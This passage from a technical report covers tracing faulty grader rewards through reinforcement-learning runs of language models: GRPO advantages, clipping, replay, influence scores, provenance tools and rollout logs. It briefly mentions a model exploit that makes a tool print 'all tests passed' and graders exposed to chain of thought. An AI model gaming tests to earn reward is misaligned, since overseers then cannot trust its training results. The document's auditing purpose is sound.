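| Group mean and standard deviation | 0.375, 0.484 | 0.375, 0.484 | Recompute all eight advantages after a correction |
| Advantage used | +1.29 | +1.29 | Measure the size of the error |
| Tokens in the loss | 850 of 1,204 | 850 of 1,204 | See which text the reward could reinforce |
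| Tokens clipped | 9 | 61 | See how much of the rollout the update ignored |
| Sampling version and version updated | 420, 422 | 420, 424 | Measure how out of date the rollout was |
| Last checkpoint before, first after | 420, 440 | 420, 440 | Choose where to restart or compare |

A query for r-90541 alone would return only steps 423 and 425. If the trainer shuffles rollouts individually, the group's other seven rollouts may be in different minibatches, and their altered advantages may have entered all eight steps. The query therefore has to go from the changed reward to its group, then to all the group's rollouts, and then to their steps. With batch-wide normalization, the changed reward affects every minibatch even if the trainer keeps each group together, because it alters the standard deviation used for the whole batch.

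The *loss mask* determines which tokens an advantage applies to. Abdulsalam and colleagues mask the prompt and anything after the model stopped. For an agent, the mask usually also excludes tool output, since the model didn't write it. If an exploit makes a tool print "all tests passed", the model learns to issue the command that printed that line, but not to write the line itself.

*Clipping* limits how much a rollout can affect an update once the policy has changed. For each token, the trainer divides the probability under the current weights by the probability when the model sampled it. Abdulsalam and colleagues set the limits of this ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 at sampling and now has 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is positive, the token adds nothing to the gradient, because the ratio is above 1.2. If its advantage is negative, the update still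 pushes its probability down.

Correcting an advantage can change which tokens are clipped. The advantage of r-90541 should have been −0.58, so some of the 61 tokens that the trainer ignored in step 425 would have contributed to a correct update. A step can therefore need examination even if every token in the affected rollout was clipped, since the fault may have removed a contribution that the update should have included. To recompute the step, an investigator needs the corrected advantage, the sampling probabilities, and the clipping limits. DAPO has separate lower and upper limits, so the record should include both.

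Clipping becomes more common as a rollout gets older. In the first step after sampling, the current weights are the same ones that generated the rollout, so the ratios are close to 1. By step 425, the trainer had changed the weights four times. In asynchronous training, a rollout may go unused for much longer, and some systems keep old rollouts in a buffer and reuse them.

Ending a search at the grader's repair can also miss affected updates, because the trainer may still use rollouts that the old grader scored. Suppose the corrected grader takes over after step 430, but 300 rollouts with rewards from the old one are still in the queue. The trainer might use the last of them at step 436, so an investigator who stopped at step 430 would miss six steps that may have used faulty rewards. A query that starts from the old grader's hash and follows the link table to the last use would find them.

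### Replaying training from a log

A team that has recorded every use of every rollout might hope to rerun training without the wrong rewards. Research on *exact unlearning* examines the similar problem of producing the model that training would have given if certain examples had never been used. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a training system that logs enough to do this for ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset.

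The log works at the level of the *microbatch*, the set of examples that the GPU processes at once. The trainer adds up the gradients of several microbatches before it makes an optimizer step. For each one, the system writes 32 bytes:

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short tag for checking the list of examples | 8 |
| Seed for the random number generators | 8 |
| Learning rate, which sets the size of the update | 4 |
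| Number of the optimizer step | 4 |
| Number of examples | 2 |
| Flags, including whether the optimizer step follows | 2 |
| Checksum for detecting damage to the entry | 4 |

A separate file lists the example identifiers in order. To remove some examples, the system loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used and repeats training from there. It keeps every remaining example in its original position and fills the gaps with dummy text with zero weight.

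Abdullah X compared the result with a separate run that still had access to the deleted text but gave it zero weight. The two runs produced bit-identical weights and optimizer states. This held for four deletion patterns in a 160-million-parameter model, for the deletion of a random 5% of the data in a model with about 2.8 billion parameters, and for the deletion of 400 of 4,000 examples in a 1.2-billion-class Llama model. The runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes there.

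When Abdullah X packed the remaining examples together to close the gaps left by the removed ones, the same data produced different weights. "The model trained without these examples" can therefore mean several different models, and a team has to decide which one it wants before starting a replay.

In Abdullah X's system, deleting an example leaves the other examples' contributions unchanged because the system adds them up without dividing by their number. In GRPO, however, deleting the wrongly accepted rollout would leave seven advantages that the trainer had calculated from the wrong mean. A replay should therefore keep all eight rollouts and give them the corrected advantages. Its log would also need to include the sampling probabilities, loss masks and clipping limits.

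Even then, the replay would differ from a run with correct grades from the start. After the first corrected step, the weights differ from the original ones, but the stored rollouts still come from the original model. The replay therefore estimates what the model would have learned from the same rollouts with correct grades. If the team instead generates new rollouts with the corrected model, the run is more realistic, but it will differ from the original partly by chance.

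For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log entries and the list of identifiers took up about 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint. The main burden is computing time, because a replay has to start before the first affected example. Abdullah X had to repeat about 41% of the steps to delete only late examples. If the examples are scattered at random, the expected share is about m/(m + 1), where m is the number of affected positions, so one position means repeating half the run on average and 20 mean repeating about 95%. Removing a random 5% of examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

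A replay saves more the later a grading fault first affects the run. If an attacker changed a test file near the end, the replay could start shortly before the change. But a task with a faulty test may appear throughout the run, in which case a replay saves almost nothing over starting again.

Abdullah X demonstrated exact replay only on a single GPU, with fixed software and hardware. Large reinforcement learning runs spread the work over many GPUs, which may add numbers in a different order. The method also has to be in place before training begins, because nobody can reconstruct missing seeds and batch order afterward.

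### Where exact tracing ends

With complete records, an investigator can list exactly which steps used rewards from a faulty grader. If the corrected grader is reliable, the investigator can also list which steps used advantages that the fault changed. If the earliest of these is step 421, the weights were free of the fault until that step's update.

As in the leap-year run, every later step starts from altered weights, which also generate the later batches. If the grades in step 421 had been correct, the model might have generated different answers, which would have earned different rewards and passed through the filters differently.

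The optimizer also carries the error into later updates. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages, called *moments*, for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. With the usual settings, a gradient's contribution to the first average falls to about 12% of its initial size after 20 steps, and its contribution to the second falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Adam can therefore change the weights even when the new gradient is zero, so Abdullah X's system has to skip an optimizer step when a deletion leaves that step with no examples.

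Every later weight, optimizer moment and rollout therefore depends on step 421, but this doesn't show how much the model changed. A few altered advantages may have no noticeable effect among millions of sound ones, or they may start a behavior that later rewards reinforce. An investigator should report the number of affected updates, which is counted from the records, separately from the size of their effect, which is estimated.

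### Estimating how much the model changed

One way to estimate the effect is to calculate an *influence score*, which measures how a piece of training data changed some property of the model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a score for PPO. In each round of training, the policy collects data, the trainer makes several optimizer steps, and the updated policy collects the data for the next round. The score covers the effects within one round.

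For each record, the method calculates the gradient of its training loss. It also calculates the gradient of a target, such as the probability of a certain action or an estimate of the policy's expected reward. It then compares the directions of the two gradients. A record's score is positive if it moved the weights in a direction that raises the target, and negative if it moved them the other way.

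Hu and colleagues examined the most harmful records in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid. They checked the records' advantages by playing many games onward from the same positions. Many of the advantages had the wrong sign, and the errors were large. This suggests that influence scores could help locate damaging rewards, although these errors came from PPO's advantage estimates, not a faulty grader.

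Removing records with negative scores also improved training. Across six games and control tasks, the method needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Hu and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. The filter discarded about half the data, and total running time fell to about a quarter. But removing every record with a negative score often worked less well than removing only some of them, probably because the effects of individual records don't add up.

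Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score has no clear counterfactual meaning. It leaves out everything after the current round, so it doesn't estimate what the final model would have been like without the record. It also treats Adam as a simpler optimizer, and they had not extended the method to GRPO.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to follow the effect across rounds by asking how the final policy would differ if the trainer had skipped one use of a record in one minibatch and then continued, with all later data changing accordingly. A record that the trainer used four times has four separate scores, so the calculation needs the same information that the link table holds.

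Running the training again for every use would be far too slow. RL-IF instead estimates the small change in the weights that the omission causes, called d here, and updates it at each later step:

new d = d − ηHd + S·d₀

Here η is the learning rate, and H describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. The term ηHd is the *optimization effect*, which occurs because later steps start from different weights. The term S·d₀ is the *sampling effect*, where d₀ is the change in the policy that collected the current round's data, and S converts that change into a change in the update. The round where the omission happens has no sampling effect, because the policy had already collected that round's data. Finally, the method compares d with the gradient of the target.

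Liu and colleagues tested the scores on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each, retrained over two rounds, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for Ant and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. A version of the one-round method scored 0.06 and 0.14. RL-IF did better, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks, which is too little to rank individual rewards by the harm they did.

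Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference for the two robots but seemed to matter more in FrozenLake. There, the full method reached a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects of removing single records, compared with 0.46 without the sampling effect. The 0.46 figure was very uncertain, and the one-round method reached 0.54. Liu and colleagues say it is still an open question when the sampling effect becomes important.

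A record's measured effect can depend on the time span considered. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records looked harmful after one round but helped the policy over several. A developer who judged a faulty grader by the next few updates could misjudge its longer-term effect in the same way.

Liu and colleagues also used their scores to filter training data. On six games and control tasks, the filter cut the data needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. On the toxicity task with GPT-Neo 2.7B, it made training more than three times as fast. A filter can work well without accurate scores for every record, as long as the records it discards are harmful on average. The language-model experiment was also small. Each round had 64 rollouts of 30 tokens, the trainer changed only a small set of added weights, and the scores covered at most two rounds at a time.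 An investigation of a large model may have to cover hundreds of steps and much longer rollouts.

Neither method yet fits a grading fault in GRPO. Liu and colleagues avoid clipping because its abrupt limits don't suit their approximation, and their derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than Adam. They also remove one record at a time, whereas correcting a grade changes the advantages across a whole group. In the first worked example, the correction lowers one advantage by 1.87, raises two by 0.44 and raises five by 0.20. An influence estimate for that correction would have to combine all eight changes, each multiplied by the gradient of its rollout. Neither paper tests such an estimate.

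A team can instead retrain from an earlier checkpoint with corrected rewards and measure the difference directly, but training runs also vary by chance. Removing a single record often changes the policy less than this variation does, so Liu and colleagues retrained 32 times for each subset and averaged the results. A difference between the original run and one corrected run is therefore weak evidence that the wrong rewards caused it.

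## What experiment trackers, metadata stores and training frameworks already record

Teams seldom have to build lineage records from scratch. Data lineage tools track where files and tables come from, experiment trackers log machine learning experiments, and training frameworks save some details of each rollout. But many of these tools treat a whole dataset or training run as one item, which is too coarse to trace a single reward. Those that log individual rollouts may leave out the grader.

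### Things, processes and links

Most tools that track the origin of data, or its *provenance*, record things, the processes that used or made them, and the links between the two. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted a general version of this model in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) calls a thing an *entity* and a process an *activity*. An *agent* is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for either. A *usage* link connects an activity to an entity it used, and a *generation* link connects an entity to the activity that produced it.

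ML Metadata, an open-source TensorFlow library from Google, applies the same idea to machine learning. It calls things *artifacts*, processes *executions*, and the links between them *events*. A *context* groups related artifacts and executions, such as everything from one experiment. The library stores these records in an ordinary database such as MySQL or PostgreSQL.

The table below translates one event into both vocabularies: the grading of rollout r-88213, one of the two divisible-by-four programs in the leap-year group.

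| Part of the event | In PROV | In ML Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout 6d1e, task 5d20, grader a61c and grader input b840 | Four entities | Four artifacts |
| Grading attempt 1, at 09:14:52 | Activity | Execution |
| The attempt reads those four items | Four usage links | Four input events |
| Reward of 1.0 | Entity | Artifact |
| The attempt produces the reward | Generation link | Output event |
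| The team responsible for the grader | Agent | Context that represents an owner |
| Run-07, branch b | Collection of the run's rewards | Context that represents a run |

Some terms have different meanings in PROV and ML Metadata. An *attribution* connects an entity to a responsible agent in PROV, but an artifact to a context in ML Metadata. A team exporting records from one to the other has to translate these links by meaning rather than by name.

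In PROV, an entity has fixed aspects, so Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities. Adding the test for 1900 to the leap-year task would likewise create a second entity, connected to the first by a link called a *revision*. Someone investigating a grading fault could follow that link from task 5d20 to the corrected task, c8e6.

PROV also separates what an activity used from its *plan*, the steps that an agent intended it to follow. A team could record the configured grader as the plan and the script that ran as a used entity. In the Harbor example, where a `test.sh` file silently replaces the configured grader, a search for tasks where the two entries differ would find every affected task.

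The third distinction is between using something and being affected by it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. PROV lets the user decide when one entity has influenced another.

The math checker erred only on reference answers of 10,000 or more, so the fault could affect only rewards for tasks with answers that large. But every reward from the checker has a usage link and a generation link leading back to the faulty code. A search of the graph therefore returns a list of candidates, and the team still needs the conditions of the fault to narrow it down.

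ML Metadata can trace a model back to the data that went into it, or a dataset forward to every model trained on it. TensorFlow's documentation describes the forward search as a way to "mark models based upon bad data". Both searches depend on every input and output being recorded as an event. In TensorFlow's example, the developer's code declares each one, so if a grading script downloaded a package without declaring it, no link to that package would be recorded.

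### Which rows produced this row?

In TensorFlow's examples, a whole dataset or model is one artifact. Database researchers have studied the finer question of which input rows produced a particular output row. This is much closer to asking which rewards produced an advantage.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main kinds of database provenance using a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. HarborCruz is in the result because of two rows, its agency entry and its only boat tour. BayTours offers two boat tours, so its *lineage* contains three rows, although either tour would have been enough. *Why-provenance* shows this by listing the two sufficient combinations of rows separately. *How-provenance* adds a formula for how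 the rows combine, and *where-provenance* identifies the cell from which a value, such as the phone number, was copied.

Lineage fits group-relative advantages well. Under Cheney and colleagues' rule for queries that total or average groups of rows, the lineage of each result is every row in its group. The average reward of the leap-year group therefore has eight rows in its lineage, and so does each advantage calculated from it.

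Where-provenance identifies the cell a value was copied from, so it is less useful for rewards. A trainer that adds a test score and a length penalty computes a new number instead of copying one. The component scores and the formula that combined them are closer to how-provenance.

Database provenance also doesn't cover rows that are missing from the output. In the formal definition that Cheney and colleagues use, a row that is not in the result has no lineage. If the trainer drops a group because all its rewards are equal, the training batch has no row to trace, so the lineage record still needs to include the filter decision.

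*Proof-of-Retention* (2026) describes a way to audit data that organizations share. It defines forward and backward queries for database rows, which work much as they do for rewards.

Software can answer such queries in two ways. The *eager* approach stores the links while computing the result. This slows the computation and takes up space, but the links remain available if the source data is lost. The *lazy* approach stores nothing extra and works out a row's origin only on request. This adds no overhead during the computation, but it requires the source data and a record of the exact calculation. *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024), a paper about a database query language, notes that the eager approach stores complete provenance for every row, even though debugging may require it for only a few.

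Reward records can combine eager and lazy methods. The link from a reward to its grader has to be eager, because the grader may have changed or disappeared by the time somebody investigates. The links among the members of a group can be lazy. In a group of eight, where each reward affects all eight advantages, recording every link would take 64 links, but a shared group identifier lets an investigator find the other seven rollouts when necessary. Cheney and colleagues describe a data warehouse system, WHIPS, that also combines the two methods when it handles totals and averages.

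### Experiment trackers and pipeline standards

Developers can use MLflow and Weights & Biases to record and compare experiments and to trace individual function calls. OpenLineage is an open standard for reporting how datasets move through a company's data pipelines. The table compares what an investigator can learn about a grading call from each one.

| Tool | What it records automatically | Smallest unit | Link from a grading call to its code |
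|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Git branch, commit and whether there are uncommitted changes | One trace | To a commit |
| Weights & Biases runs | Git commit | One training run | To the run's commit only |
| Weights & Biases Artifacts | Versions of each dataset | One dataset version | None; it tracks data, not calls |
| Weights & Biases Weave | Code, inputs and outputs of each traced function | One function call | To the function's own code |
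| OpenLineage | Jobs, their runs, and the datasets they read and write | One run of a job, with links down to columns | Only if each call is a separate run |

MLflow has optional version tracking that creates or reuses a version for each combination of branch, commit and "dirty" state (whether there are uncommitted changes). MLflow's example shows the dirty state as a single flag. If versions use only this flag to account for uncommitted changes, a developer who edits `test_leap_year.py` twice without committing would get the same version both times, even though the two files could give different rewards.

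A commit doesn't cover every part of a grader, so a team that uses MLflow should add its own hash of the grader. MLflow attaches metadata to each trace as pairs of names and text values that nobody can change afterward. This suits the original grader and task hashes, since a later correction would need a separate entry anyway.

Developers may also have to link the traces to the version. Databricks' *Track versions of Git-based applications with MLflow* tells them to call `set_active_model`, which links later traces to a named version of the application. If no version record has that name, the function creates one, so a misspelled name could split one grader's history in two.

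Weights & Biases also records the Git commit for each run automatically. *Reproducing W&B Runs*, the Kempner Institute's guide for Harvard researchers, advises them to enter the dataset version and random seed in the run's settings themselves. Its example dataset version is "v3", a label typed by hand. According to a Microsoft marketing sheet, the Weights & Biases Artifacts feature can record dataset versions instead, but a dataset version does not show which version of the grader scored a particular rollout.

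Weave, the Weights & Biases tool for tracing function calls, comes closest to recording single grading events. A developer marks a Python function as an *Op*, and Weave logs the inputs and outputs of each call. It creates a new version of the Op if the code has changed since the last call. Weights & Biases notes that Weave captures the code even if the developer never committed the change. If one Op calls another, Weave records that too, so an investigator can see which judge a reward function called.

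The Op version covers only the function, but a grader also includes its test files. Suppose a team marks the function in `run_tests.py` as an Op. If a colleague adds the test for 1900 to `test_leap_year.py`, the Op version stays the same because the function's code hasn't changed. The team can record such changes by passing the task and grader hashes to the function as inputs or by attaching them to each call as custom attributes, which Weave allows.

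Weave can also leave calls unrecorded. If a program never calls `weave.init()`, marked functions run normally but Weave does not track them. Developers can also set a sampling rate, and at a rate of 0.1 Weave traces about one call in ten. This is reasonable for monitoring a busy application, but a forward query over those traces would miss about 90% of the rewards from a faulty grader. A grading Op should therefore have a rate of 1, and the team should compare the number of calls in Weave with the number of rewards the trainer received.

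Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, can send its results to Weave through an add-on called inspect-wandb. The add-on creates a trace for each task, sample, solver (the part that produces the answer) and scorer, so a reader can examine the scorer's work separately from the model's. But when a developer repeats the same set of evaluations in the same log folder, the add-on updates a single run, so a reader can't tell from the run identifier alone which repetition produced a score.

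Call traces record a corrected score only if the correction comes from a new call. If an engineer re-grades a sample by calling a marked scoring function again, Weave logs the second call with its own code version and output. Weave does not log the change if the engineer replaces the number in a results file, because no call takes place.

OpenLineage traces whole datasets and columns rather than individual rows. A *job* is a repeated process, a *run* is one execution of it, and a *dataset* may be a database table or a folder of files. OpenLineage's *Object Model* describes how a receiving system builds a graph by combining reports from many jobs. If a company keeps a million rewards in one table, the graph shows that table as one dataset. OpenLineage can also record that the final-reward column came from the test-score and length-penalty columns. This helps users find every report or model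 that used a bad column, but not the bad rows themselves.

Until recently, the OpenLineage standard had trouble with data that came from outside tracked datasets. An OpenLineage proposal gives the example of a job that fills a dataset from an external service but has no place to describe how it calculated a column. A hosted judge that returns scores would be such a service. The documentation now describes a lineage *facet* (an optional block of extra information) that can link fields and connect jobs without a dataset in between. According to the documentation, when this facet is present, receiving systems should not assume that every input affected every output. Under that assumption, a job with four inputs and three outputs would appear to have 12 links, some of them false.

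OpenLineage is in active use. Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, released a new version of its OpenLineage connector in May 2026, according to its changelog. Support varies among the systems that receive OpenLineage events. AWS's *What is OpenLineage?* lists separate events for runs, dataset changes and job changes, but Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio accepts only run events. It would not accept a grader's new settings if a team reported them as a job change.

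### Rollout logs in training frameworks

Training frameworks record the individual rollouts that pipeline tools leave out, but their logs can differ, as three examples show. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* describes the files from Tinker, the company's training service. Verifiers is an open-source library for building environments and their graders. NVIDIA's *Model-call capture* describes an optional log in NeMo Gym, which provides environments and collects rollouts. In the table, "not listed" means that the log format's documentation does not mention the field, though a team may be able to add it.

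| Field | Tinker | verifiers | NeMo Gym model-call capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Separate folder | Separate results folder | Not in the rollout identifier |
| Rollout | Iteration, group and trajectory numbers | Unique trajectory identifier | Task, rollout and attempt numbers |
| Group | Group number | Example identifier | Task number |
| Policy version | Step of the sampling model | Model name | Model reference |
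| Text | Four groups per iteration by default | Prompt and completion | Captured requests and responses |
| Reward | Total, final and per step | Total, with optional values per turn | In a separate rollout record |
| Advantage | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Errors | Not listed | Error and stopping condition | Error details and interrupted replies |
| **Grader version** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** |
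| **Task hash** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** |
| **Optimizer steps that used the reward** | **Iteration number only** | **Not listed** | **Not listed** |

Tinker writes one line for each trajectory, with the iteration number and the sampling model's step. A reader can use these to estimate how old the weights were when they generated the rollout. The iteration number identifies the optimizer step only if the trainer takes one optimizer step per iteration.

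Tinker also saves the run's settings and a list of the code changes that were uncommitted when training started (a diff). The diff would show edits that a commit identifier misses, but not edits made after that. Thinking Machines lists the saved files but doesn't describe any of them as containing the commit to which the diff applies. Without that commit, a reader can see what the developer changed but cannot rebuild the complete grader.

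The default settings also limit re-grading. Tinker saves full transcripts, with grading details, for only four groups at a time. If a batch has 64 groups, an investigator would have every reward but the text behind only about 6% of them. Raising the limit before the run solves this. Groups with equal rewards are harder to recover, because Tinker drops them before training and does not count them in any iteration. Thinking Machines mentions totals for their tokens and cost, but no record of their individual rewards. If weak tests accepted all eight programs in a leap-year group, that group could appear only in those totals.

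The verifiers library can save much less about each rollout than it keeps in memory. The object in memory includes the trajectory identifier, reward, advantage, token probabilities, timing and any error. The saved file always includes the task name, prompt, completion and reward, but the trajectory identifier and advantage are in the turn-by-turn history, which is saved only if the developer requests it.

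A grader hash is easy to add to verifiers, because environments can put their own fields in the rollout object and developers can choose which to save. A reward function receives the same object, so it could write the hash when it grades the rollout.

Resuming an interrupted evaluation is riskier. Suppose a run of 100 rollouts crashes after 60, and a developer repairs the tests before restarting it. The library checks that the environment's name, the model, and the numbers of examples and rollouts match the saved ones. If the environment kept its name, these checks would pass, and the results file would mix 60 scores from the old tests with 40 from the new ones. A grader hash on each line would show which tests produced each score.

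NeMo Gym's capture feature records the requests, responses, tool calls, reasoning, token counts and errors that pass through its model servers. It is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, it applies to every model server of the standard type in the run. If a judge uses one of those servers and the grader's code labels the request with the rollout identifier, the log will contain the exact text the judge received and its raw reply. An investigator could then check whether the judge had seen the model's chain of thought.

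That log is less complete than it appears. A request without the rollout label goes through normally, but NeMo Gym does not record it. If the capture fails, the software reports the problem and lets the request continue, which protects the training run but leaves a gap in the log. The log also includes only calls to models, so it can contain a tool's output if the model later read it, but not what the tool did.

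The identifiers can also be confused between runs, because they contain numbers for the task, rollout and attempt but not for the run. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to use separate folders for jobs whose numbers overlap. When the software resends the same attempt, it first deletes any earlier capture of it, including one left by a killed process. A team investigating such failures should copy the capture before a restart. It also has to keep the capture folder, because the shorter version attached to the rollout record leaves out the raw requests and responses.

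A simpler format can be enough for a small study. *PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, a published collection of data from GRPO runs, has one rollout file for each optimizer step. Each line contains a trajectory's prompt, response and reward. If each trajectory contributes to only one step, its file is enough to identify that step. The prompts are stored as text, so a researcher would also need the original token IDs to repeat an update exactly.

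### A graph for versions and a table for rollouts

A large training team can combine a tool like ML Metadata, which is good at following long chains of versions, with rollout logs, which are good at holding many similar events. The metadata graph would contain runs, branches, grader and task manifests, environments, checkpoints and finished models. One table would have a row for each rollout, and another would link rollouts to optimizer steps. Each rollout's row would store the hashes of its grader and task, and the graph would have an entry under each hash.

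The buggy `run_tests.py` appeared in five grader manifests, and the graph links the file to all five. The investigator searches the rollout table for the manifests' hashes, then uses the link table to find the optimizer steps that used those rollouts. The graph then shows which checkpoints were saved after those steps and which models continued from them. It can also include any new model that another team trained on transcripts from one of those models.

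The rollout table should use *column-based* storage, which keeps all the values of one column together. A search for a grader hash can then read that column without loading prompts or transcripts. The hashes also compress well, because thousands of neighboring rows may contain the same value. Full transcripts can stay in separate storage, with only their hashes and locations in the table.

A graph with a node for every rollout would need far more entries than the rollout table. The table records the grading of r-88213 in one row, while ML Metadata needs nine entries: three new artifacts (for the rollout, the grader's input and the reward), one execution and five events. The task and grader already have artifacts, which all their rollouts share.

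Some of those shared nodes would have millions of links. A grader that issued five million rewards would have a link to each one, and a forward query would have to follow them all. Advantages would add even more links. If they were normalized across a batch of 512 rollouts, linking every reward directly to every advantage would take 262,144 links. Connecting them through a node for the calculation would cut that to 1,024, but a batch identifier in the table records the same relationship without any links.

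ML Metadata has had trouble with large entries. In *[backend] Received message larger than max when creating MLMD artifact*, user lifo9 reports that Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs machine learning jobs and uses ML Metadata, failed when a job tried to save a large set of classification results. The message was about 91 MB, and the limit was about 4 MB. That limit applies to a single message, so the failure does not show how many small entries the database can hold. It suggests storing bulk data elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the metadata.

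The best argument for a single system is that it keeps the records consistent. With two systems, a worker might add a rollout with grader hash a61c and then crash before it saves the grader's manifest. The rollout's row would then refer to a missing manifest, and an investigator might not notice until months later. A single relational database can reject a row whose grader is not in the database, and it can save either all or none of the reward, its links and the manifest. The team also has only one system to back up, protect and search.

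A single system also doesn't require special graph software. *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs* (HumairAK, 2025) proposes replacing ML Metadata in Kubeflow Pipelines with ordinary database tables. One table holds artifacts, and another links them to the tasks that used or produced them. The change would remove two services and let the main server write directly to the database. A training team could put its rollout table in the same database and search rollouts and artifacts with one query.

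The proposal also shows how changing systems can damage lineage. An automated review of the draft found that it stored every artifact as an ordinary output, even if the caller had marked it as the output of one pass through a loop, so a reader could no longer tell which pass had produced it. Another review found that the code allowed updates to a task after its run had ended. Both faults would matter in a reward record, because an investigator needs to separate attempts and trust that nobody has rewritten old ones. The draft also left the conversion of existing records for later work.

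ML Metadata is still available. Google's *ML Metadata* lists version 1.21.0, with builds for Python 3.10 to 3.13, and Kubeflow's *ML Metadata* still described it as part of the 26.03 release. HumairAK planned the replacement for version 3.0 of Kubeflow Pipelines, so a team that expects to need its records for years should be able to export them as plain files. Content hashes help because they stay the same in a new database.

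A small team can reasonably start with one relational database if it keeps versions and rollouts in separate tables. If searches or writes become too slow, the team can move the rollout table to column-based storage without changing any identifiers. After the move, the database can no longer reject rows with missing graders, so the team needs a regular check that every grader and task hash in the rollout table has a manifest in the graph. This check works best during training, while the grader's files still exist and someone can save the missing manifest.

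## How much detail to keep: single rollouts or batch summaries

The rollout table gains a row for every attempt the model makes. A team may ask whether it could instead keep a *batch summary*, a record of totals for each optimizer step. Researchers who track the origins of scientific data face a similar choice. *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) calls a record for each measurement fine-grained and a record for a whole file of measurements coarse-grained. It describes balancing the two as one of the field's core challenges, because fine-grained records take more storage and computing power, while coarse-grained records can express less.

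### Five levels of detail

Suppose that a run produces 100 million rollouts. Each optimizer step uses 128 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts, so the run takes about 98,000 steps. The team could keep any of the following:

1. *Run configuration.* One file lists the settings, the dataset and the graders that the run was meant to use.
2. *Batch summary.* Each step has one entry with the average reward and the hash of every grader that scored a rollout in that step.
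3. *Counts per grader and task.* Each step has one entry for every combination of grader hash and task hash, with the number of rollouts and the sum of their rewards.
4. *Short record.* Each rollout has one row with its hashes, scores, advantage and step, but no text.
5. *Short record and full transcript.* The team also keeps everything the model read and wrote.

The files from Thinking Machines' Tinker service already cover every level of detail except the counts, though by default they include transcripts for only a few groups. The averages for each iteration include measures such as total reward and whether answers had the right format. They don't include grader hashes, which a team would have to add before it could use the averages to trace a fault.

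| What an investigator wants to know | Run configuration | Batch summary | Counts per grader and task | Short record | Record and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run use the faulty grader? | Only if nobody changed graders during the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which steps used its rewards? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many of a step's rewards came from it? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
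| Which steps used a task with faulty tests? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which grader and task produced this reward? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which rewards would a corrected grader change? | No | No | No | Only if the component scores are enough | Yes |
| When did a suspicious behavior first appear? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approximate size for 100 million rollouts | Under 1 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB | 20 GB | 8 TB |

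If each task appears once per step, each entry in a batch summary describes one group. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1 and an entry lists eight rollouts and five successes. An investigator can use those counts to calculate the group's average reward and the advantage of a success or a failure, but can't tell which five rollouts succeeded.

Keeping only counts also means the team must decide in advance which questions it will want to answer. If a grader fails only on rollouts longer than 50,000 tokens, or only on one machine, counts per grader and task can't separate those rollouts from the rest. A short record of each rollout that included its length and machine would let the team search for them, even if nobody had anticipated the problem.

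Investigators may have to repeat such searches several times. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 estimates of the share of training episodes that exposed the chain of thought to graders, from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it had believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, but then found more. With a row for each rollout, a team can run a new search whenever it discovers another source.

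### What a summary of the whole step loses

Suppose that a fault exposes a share p of tasks, and that these tasks are scattered independently through the run. The chance that none of a step's 128 tasks is exposed is (1 − p)^128, so the share of steps with at least one exposed task is:

1 − (1 − p)^128

An investigator with only batch summaries must treat every reward in those steps as possibly exposed. The table applies the formula to three shares close to those in the chain-of-thought cases. Neither company has published how its exposed rollouts were spread over optimizer steps, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for those models.

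| Share of tasks exposed | Steps with an exposed task | Rewards actually exposed | Rewards in the marked steps | Rewards marked for each one exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Nearly 100% | 8 million | 100 million | 12.5 |
| 1.5% | 86% | 1.5 million | 86 million | 57 |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 10,000 | 1.3 million | 127 |

The last column rises as the fault gets rarer, because one exposed task casts doubt on the other 127 tasks in its step. But the summaries also mark fewer steps when the fault is rare, so the investigator has less to check. The summaries needlessly mark the most rewards when the fault exposes about 4% of tasks, wrongly marking about 95% of all rewards in the run.

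The extra rewards take time to check. If rerunning the tests takes ten seconds of processor time per rollout, checking 1.5 million rollouts takes about 4,200 processor-hours, and checking 86 million takes about 238,000.

A short record shows which rollouts to re-grade, and the results can narrow the list of affected steps. The record alone does not change the 86% of steps that used an exposed reward, since that figure is already correct. Suppose a corrected grader changes a reward in only one of every 50 exposed groups. The share of tasks counted as affected then falls from 1.5% to 0.03%, and the share of steps falls from 86% to 3.8%. A team with only batch summaries cannot narrow the list this way.

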